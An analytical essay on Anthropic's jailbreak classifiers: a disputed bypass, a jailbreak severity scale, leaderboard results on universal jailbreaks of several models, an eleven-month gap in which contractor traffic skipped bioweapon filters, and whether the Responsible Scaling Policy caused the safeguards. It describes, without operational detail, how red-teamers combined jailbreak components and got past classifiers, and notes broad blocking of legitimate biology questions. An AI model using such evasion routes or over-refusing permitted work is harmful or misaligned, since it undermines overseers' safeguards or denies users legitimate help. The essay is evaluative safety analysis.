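This is good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked on harder problems. Anthropic said it unlocked only one kind of behaviour, but officials could hardly have confirmed that in the day or so before they acted. The demonstration code is also awkward for Anthropic, because writing exploits is on the company's own list of work that Fable 5 should refuse to do for anyone. The classifiers had failed by that standard, even if they let through nothing new.

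Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see what the new classifier added. Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. The published evidence suggests Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor. If so, the fix made programmers' work slightly worse and added very little protection.

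Anthropic gave a similar answer to a separate public claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported that the company had examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trick that gets one borderline answer to a method that removes all safeguards. After the suspension, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that companies and governments could at least describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

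| Axis | Question | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools or models can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack or target does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
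| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still be too fiddly for most of them to get working.

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has uncovered a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair exists, but they cannot lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate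 a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the reported bypass would also rate CJS-0, however easy it was to find or use.

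So the scale would have settled the June dispute in the company's favour if everyone had accepted its comparison with other models, which is the most debatable part of the design. Anthropic's 2024 policy on CBRN weapons used a fixed baseline from 2023, but the CJS scale's baseline is whatever is available on the day. One reason to treat software differently is that defenders can repair a flaw once a common tool can find it. But under this rule, a single powerful model with poor safeguards makes jailbreaks of every other model look less serious.

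### How other companies' safeguards compare

Models like that were already on sale in July 2026. FAR.AI, the research organisation that had earlier tested ChatGPT Agent, attacked four companies' leading models in the same way and published the results as a ranking. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and using software to combine them. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

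| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain alone cost an estimated $24. These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a real attacker's budget.

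Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four domains. This would be consistent with the company improving its biology safeguards and neglecting the rest, though FAR.AI's tests cannot show the cause.

The test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT, but many could still exist. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, the result implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would work. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 working ones could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They call their test a minimal standard, meaning that a model that fails it is certainly behind the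 state of the art, but one that passes may still be insecure.

The standard is a minimum, but it is still informative because FAR.AI based it on defences that other developers already use and have described publicly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the best results to more than a year of steady investment. A would-be attacker whom Claude turns away can switch to the most weakly defended model that is capable enough for the job, which in July cost less than a restaurant dinner for two.

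F5 Labs, part of a security company, found a similar gap with its own index in August. Fable 5 scored 98.01, and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 97.40, so the index seems to reflect little of the difference that Fable 5's much stricter classifiers make.

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours between models released about six months apart. He attributed the gain to engineering work on safeguards. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

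Those figures predate Fable 5, and seven hours is not long for a determined group. But the institute's team is unusually good at finding jailbreaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August disclosures that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. He added that even the institute probably falls far short of what attackers could achieve.

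Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That does not rule out a jailbreak rated "high" on Anthropic's own scale, so the claim is weaker than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of any kind for Fable 5.

### Eleven months of contractor traffic without filters

All of these tests measure how hard it is to get past a classifier that is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for almost a year its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running for a large group of people.

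The group consisted of contractors who talk to Claude and rate its responses to produce training data. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) drew on the company's latest risk report. The classifiers did not check any traffic on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. They produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each on average.

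The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging for review, so the offline monitors had no data to check. The layers of defence were supposed to fail independently, but this one setting disabled several of them.

Outside firms had vetted the contractors. Many of these firms could not have screened out even the least sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for, people with a basic technical education who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of those firms.

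To check for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming. The company reviewed the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

That is reassuring and fits the general expectation that very few people want to build such weapons. But the search covered only what the contractors wrote, and a careful attacker would have asked questions that look harmless unless they are read alongside the answers.

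Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to worry most about similar gaps it has not found. He wrote that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route with no classifiers. He pointed to another incident in the same report, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low.

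Outside testers are a further exception, made deliberately because they cannot measure what a model can do if classifiers keep stopping it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after incidents in testers' own computing environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The company also extended its offline monitoring to most of its staff's use of AI agents.

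While bounty hunters spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the first classifiers, tens of thousands of contractors needed no jailbreak because their traffic did not pass through the classifiers. Red-teaming could not have revealed this contractor gap, because the participants attacked the protected product. An ordinary audit of which traffic passed through the classifiers would have revealed it.

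### Biologists who lost access

Contractors had been getting too little filtering, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about health and schoolwork. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company defended the block as necessary for releasing the model, since waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed it by weeks or months. A weaker model answered the blocked questions instead. A student asking about cell division may not have noticed much difference, but a scientist paying for Fable 5's ability in biology mostly couldn't use it.

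On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier trained on a rewritten constitution that describes harmless uses in much more detail. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

Professional researchers gained much less. Questions to Fable 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Those subjects include much of the laboratory work behind public health. Anthropic cited live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came out of research on snake venom.

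The restrictions are this broad because Anthropic is now worried about experts misusing its models. Its 2025 classifiers mainly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. According to passages from its September 2026 threat report quoted by The Western Journal, the company had thought that models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could help an expert do dangerous research. It could no longer say this of its newest models. An expert seeking to do harm may ask exactly the same questions as a biologist doing legitimate work, whereas a novice's questions about making a weapon differ from most of what biologists ask.

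The threat report shows that transcripts can fail to reveal whether a user intends harm. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to research institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It described five biological cases in detail, including work on bird flu and on the family of viruses that causes smallpox. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the users were working scientists who had got around the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended any harm, but it blocked multiple accounts. Across all its case studies, Anthropic (2026) found people misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, while Fable and Mythos appeared only in a case of attempted copying.

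When a question could come from either a vaccine researcher or a weapons researcher, the company has to look at who is asking. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several models. From September, vetted biologists could apply through the program to use Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic planned the same arrangement for security professionals but had not yet opened it when Fable 5.1 came out.

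## How long the delay was, and whether capability thresholds ended it

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The delay up to that day was between about sixteen weeks and over eleven years, depending on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Delay to 22 May 2025 |
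|---|---|---|
| First research on adversarial robustness | 2013 | Over 11 years |
| First ChatGPT jailbreaks | Early December 2022 | About 2½ years |
| First version of the RSP | 19 September 2023 | 20 months |
| Anthropic's published plan to scale up classifier research | 20 May 2024 | 12 months |
| First outside attacks on the prototype | August 2024 | 9 months |
| Paper on Constitutional Classifiers | End of January 2025 | Under 4 months |

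Someone who counts OpenAI's monitor on o3 as the end point can take about five weeks off each figure.

The release came 20 months after the RSP. Anthropic published its plan for classifiers eight months into that period, and outsiders were attacking a prototype less than three months later. The paper came out almost six months after that, and the release followed in under four months. These are public dates, so they don't show when the staff started work.

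In June 2026, Anthropic needed 19 days to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier, but that job had little in common with the one that took 20 months. In 2026 Anthropic had a report describing the one technique it had to block, and its classifiers were already running on the product, so it could retrain them on that technique, test the result and accept some extra false positives. In 2023 it had no good way to produce training data about weapons, and it did not know which attacks to expect or how many wrong refusals its customers would tolerate.

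The repair also started with an unusually large team. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from elsewhere in the company. Some of the 19 days were spent dealing with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". The repair time is more fairly compared with Anthropic's 2025 statement that it would need days to weeks to reinforce its classifiers against a new jailbreak.

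### Were the models good enough?

Anthropic's method needs language models good enough to write the training examples and to serve as the classifiers. Nobody had such models in 2013 or for most of the following decade.

A classifier's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the model it is built from. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Their own system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were not released until June and autumn 2024, so Anthropic could hardly have built that particular system much earlier than it did.

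A cruder system was possible sooner. OpenAI used GPT-3 to write some of its filter's training data in 2022, and Meta trained Llama Guard on a single machine in 2023. Anthropic's researchers first prompted an ordinary language model to act as a classifier and had outsiders attack it. They later compared three prompted classifiers with their trained ones, and all three let more jailbreaks through, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

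Technical readiness therefore explains most of the eleven years, and probably a good part of the two and a half. It explains much less about 2025, when several companies had good enough models but differed widely in how much they did with them. Readiness also depends partly on effort, since the method existed in January 2025 only because Anthropic had assigned people to work on it the year before.

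### Were the classifiers too expensive?

The August 2024 prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic for Anthropic to use it in a product, and the team didn't have a version with few extra refusals until January 2025. This improvement was necessary for the release and partly explains why it came in 2025 rather than 2024.

But the classifiers were still fairly expensive when Anthropic deployed them. The published version increased computing costs by almost a quarter, and the far cheaper design with activation probes did not come until January 2026. A company waiting only for classifiers to become cheap would have waited at least another eight months.

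Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under the older ASL-2 standard and without the new classifiers, although it had the same technology and faced the same laws for both models. Anthropic said it treated them differently because their abilities differed. Opus 4 was better at tasks related to acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, and was better at using tools.

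This looks like the effect of a capability threshold, but a company without one might also have protected only its most dangerous model, especially if the classifiers were expensive and the other model was likely to handle more traffic. The comparison shows that Anthropic acted on its assessment of the danger, but not whether it needed a written policy to do so.

### Was there any serious harm to prevent?

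Weapons classifiers could prevent little harm while models were not capable enough to help people build weapons. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that stopping universal jailbreaks would reduce real-world risks "once these risks become substantial", so they evidently thought the risks were not yet substantial. If they were right, most of the delay did no harm, because a strict filter on the Claude models of 2023 would have frustrated biologists and prevented very little misuse.

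Models' growing abilities probably explain more of the timing than anything else. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 outperformed earlier models in internal tests of how well a model could advise novices on producing biological weapons.

Still, Anthropic acted without proof of danger. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of the RSP, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after the release, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. By then it had supported a large laboratory trial, but it called the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

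A company that insisted on clear evidence of danger before deploying classifiers would therefore still have been waiting in February 2026. The RSP instead put the burden of proof on showing that a model was well short of the threshold. Rising capability made classifiers worth having, but this rule may have determined how early they were deployed.

### Did the law require it?

The three sets of rules that people most often mention all came after the release.

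| Rules | Date | Time after the release of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published 10 July 2025 | 7 weeks |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Almost 7 months |

Anthropic could anticipate some of this, because the EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and drafts of the Code circulated from that November. But the company had committed to ASL-3 more than a year before the first draft.

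Anthropic describes the new rules as requiring developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A company could comply with that requirement without running any particular classifier. Karnofsky thought governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

The companies seem to have influenced the legislators, mostly, rather than the other way around. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU, Californian and New York rules. Karnofsky found that officials care a lot about whether a safeguard is feasible, and he expects governments to find it much easier to require what companies already do. Law may help to keep classifiers in place in future, but it doesn't explain well why they were deployed in May 2025.

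### The case that thresholds did it

Anthropic connected the classifiers to the RSP well before it knew whether they would work. In May 2024, it listed classifier research among its plans for meeting ASL-3 and reported that many teams' objectives in recent months had come directly from the policy. That October, it described a planned classifier that would update its score as the model wrote each token, essentially what it deployed seven months later. Sharma and colleagues wrote in a first-page note to their January 2025 paper that they had done the work as part of the company's RSP commitments.

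These statements are stronger evidence than later recollections because the people who made them could not adjust their account to fit the outcome. They are not conclusive, however, because a company with a safety policy has an incentive to present its safety research as a result of that policy, even if the researchers would have done the work anyway.

Karnofsky gives the fullest account of how the policy worked inside the company. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these subjects without something very much like the RSP. He wrote that researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to make its models resist jailbreaks.

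He put at least as much emphasis on what happened outside the research team. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them working as both changed. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions triggered the classifiers and decide who deserved an exemption. The cloud companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

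The RSP gave all the departments a public goal that the company's leaders supported. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that might affect the goal. Karnofsky thinks that without this, some teams would have prioritized the work and others would not, and the models would have ended up easy to jailbreak, because "a lot of things have to go right".

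The pressure continued after the release. When staff discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next update of the public safeguards report. Anthropic agreed with Karnofsky in its official assessment in February 2026, concluding that the RSP had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards and using the classifiers as its example.

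### How far to trust insiders

All of this testimony comes from people at Anthropic. Karnofsky also had motives to tell the story this way. He had helped invent the idea he was judging, and in the same post he was defending a new version of the RSP that relies on public goals instead of a promise to pause. The classifiers are his main example of a public goal that worked.

He also made several points that don't support his case. He thought the RSP's effect on security was mixed, because attention to a few prominent measures may have drawn effort away from routine ones. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the higher thresholds. He was "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks on these subjects had been worth so much energy. In a footnote he conceded that the researchers might have done something better with their time, although he liked that the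 project was quick and produced something useful.

This doubt about the value of the work, if anything, makes the causal claim more believable, because a company is less likely to do something of uncertain value without outside pressure or a prior promise.

According to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic generally understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something about as drastic. The threat of a pause still applied, but the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. He concluded that a commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The RSP could therefore speed up the classifiers only because the technology was nearly ready.

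Eight days before the release, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic also changed the RSP requirements it had to meet, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company made the change because the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

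The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that a company may adjust a requirement it finds hard to meet when the deadline arrives. Anthropic did not loosen the rules on resisting misuse in that amendment, however, and for the classifiers, at least, it did the work needed to meet them.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that the classifiers were a strange thing to count as a success. He believed that anyone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort. He thought the classifiers were at most a minor inconvenience to someone serious about building a biological weapon, who would spend far longer than that on the project.

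Other commenters disputed the figure. One pointed out that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, while the classifiers on Opus 4 originally covered only biological ones. A member of the team behind that example confirmed this. The team had later bypassed the biological classifiers too, with about 40 hours of work, using a method that could extract information in a range of settings. It reported the method, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong and said he would think more about it.

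He had also argued that universal jailbreaks are the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker can look for a separate jailbreak for each question. How much this matters depends on the number of questions. At ten hours each, thirty questions would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, whereas a single 40-hour jailbreak that worked on all thirty would delay the attacker by only a week. Every failed attempt in the separate searches would also give Anthropic another chance to notice. Another commenter doubted that a novice could tell a correct answer from the wrong ones found along the way.

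Habryka's objection therefore has some force when the attacker is patient and skilled, but much less for the novices Anthropic mainly had in mind in 2025. It also doesn't settle whether the RSP led to the safeguard, because the RSP could have been entirely responsible for even a weak one.

He also complained that Anthropic employees had often told him the RSP bound the company to pause under certain conditions. He argued that it never really did, because the leadership could rewrite the conditions if it thought a pause was a bad idea. If he is right, fear of a compulsory pause can't be why Anthropic built the classifiers. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thinks most of the policy's power came from everyone in the company knowing that the leadership had publicly declared a goal, so that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance.

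### Similar frameworks, different safeguards

Capability thresholds in safety frameworks do not appear to have been enough to produce good classifiers. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had frameworks, and xAI had at least a draft. A year later, FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for xAI's and Google's leading models but none for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic claimed only that "some companies" had followed it in adopting classifiers against biological weapons.

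The frameworks varied widely in what they required, and of the three early ones, only Anthropic's tied classifiers to a capability threshold. A delay under a vague framework is therefore only weak evidence that a precise one would have no effect.

OpenAI put a blocking monitor on o3 in April 2025 even though its own advisers had found the model below the High capability threshold. A company can evidently deploy a classifier even after ruling out that its model has crossed a threshold. But OpenAI explained that it expected to reach the threshold soon, so the threshold may still have affected its planning.

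Strict frameworks and classifiers may also have a common cause, since leaders who worry about biological weapons are more likely both to write a demanding framework and to pay for classifiers. The two would then go together even if the framework did nothing, so comparing companies can't separate the effect of a strict policy from the effect of the people who wanted one. Karnofsky comes close to conceding this when he writes that such policies have most of their effect in companies where some people take them seriously.

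### What happened when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with a very different version, 3.0. The old policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. The new version argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

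The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. It will delay a highly capable model to meet them only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A version released in April added that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

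Two kinds of document replace much of the old policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous the company thinks its models are and how well its safeguards work.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", and it planned to apply equally strong protections to more subjects as models became able to help experts. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the same promise. By then Anthropic had also put classifiers against cyberattacks on Fable 5, though its own rules did not require them.

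Anthropic kept the classifiers in place after February, when it dropped the threat of a pause. It relaxed some of Fable 5's rules later in the year to reduce false positives, but overall the classifiers covered far more than they had in 2025. This is evidence that a company can maintain a safeguard without a binding threat.

Anthropic's decision to keep the classifiers after dropping its promise to pause is much weaker evidence of why it built them. Keeping a system is easier than creating one, and by 2026 this one used far less computing power. The policy also still had influence, because the new version contains a written commitment to classifiers. And the models had become more dangerous by then, which would have been a reason to extend the classifiers under any policy.

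The thresholds have continued to change. In February 2026, the higher of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. By July, it covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to work on weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. The new threshold seems to require a more capable model, although it covers somewhat smaller catastrophes.

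### Research, timing and execution

The claim that "thresholds caused the classifiers" combines three separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The RSP was probably one cause of the research. The plan of May 2024 and the note on the 2025 paper both connect the research to ASL-3, and Karnofsky confirms the connection. However, Anthropic had already put filters aimed at biological misuse on its public model by July 2023, two months before the first RSP. Worry about biological weapons came first and led to both the policy and the filters. The RSP probably turned a modest filter into a large research project with a demanding standard.

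The RSP set the classifiers' release date only indirectly. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next frontier model in any case, so the date depended on when that model was ready. The threshold tied the classifiers to Opus 4, but there is no public sign that Anthropic delayed Opus 4 to wait for them.

The threshold may even have delayed the classifiers slightly. A fairly practical version existed in January 2025, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it in February because that model needed only ASL-2. A company that deployed each safeguard as soon as it worked might have deployed the classifiers up to three months earlier. But Anthropic already considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet safe enough, and engineers may have needed that time to prepare the system for real traffic.

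Karnofsky is most confident in his claim that the RSP got every part of the company to do its share, which is also the claim outsiders are least able to check. They can see some of what he describes, such as the exemption process and the consistent classifiers on partners' platforms. But for the first eleven months, the classifiers did not check any of the traffic from about 50,000 contractors. If company-wide execution was the RSP's great strength, this gap was a serious failure in that very area. A company with no such policy might have left more gaps, or might never have looked for this one.

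The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. Better language models made a robust classifier possible in about 2024, and their growing knowledge of biology made one worth having by 2025. Under the RSP, Anthropic had started work before it knew the danger was real, and had to act while still uncertain. That probably saved some time, but the evidence isn't enough to show how much.

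### If the classifiers had come six months later

Suppose Anthropic had never adopted the RSP and had released the same models on the same days, but had added its classifiers six months later than it did, on 22 November 2025. Three models that in fact had ASL-3 protection would have gone without the classifiers for a time. The six-month figure is arbitrary and only makes the question concrete.

| Model | Release date | Days without classifiers |
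|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 54 |

Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, would just have had misuse classifiers. OpenAI's models would probably have been the same, since its monitor on o3 came before Anthropic's release. Other companies might have acted more slowly without Anthropic's example.

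The harm that the classifiers prevented in those six months is roughly

harm prevented = *n* × *s* × *u* × *e* × *H*

Here *n* is the number of people who would seriously have tried to build a weapon with an AI model's help, and *s* is the share of them who would have used one of these three models. An unguarded model would have raised each person's chance of success by *u*, and the classifiers remove a fraction *e* of that increase. *H* is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds.

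With invented figures of ten attempts, a share of 30%, an extra chance of one in a thousand, classifiers that remove half of it, and 10,000 deaths, the result is

10 × 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 15 expected deaths

The answer would be 150 if the extra chance of success were one in a hundred, and zero if the models of 2025 gave no real help. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was meant to reveal more about *u*, but its results were ambiguous, so any of these answers could still be right.

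Red-teaming provides some information about *e*, but mostly for skilled attackers who are not trying to build anything. The share *s* depends on the attacker's alternatives. If an attacker could have got equally good help from another company's poorly guarded model, Anthropic's classifiers would have changed little.

The gap in the contractors' traffic provides a little evidence about *n*, because it was in effect an accidental trial of Claude without classifiers. Anthropic found no clear misuse among about 50,000 people. If its search would have caught every case, the true rate among similar people is very likely below about 6 in 100,000. But at that rate, a service with ten million users could still have up to 600 people misusing it.

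The drawbacks are the extra computing costs, the harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and whatever other work the researchers gave up. Karnofsky said Anthropic could have made its models somewhat harder to misuse on many subjects instead of very hard to misuse on a few, but he did not claim to know which would have been better.
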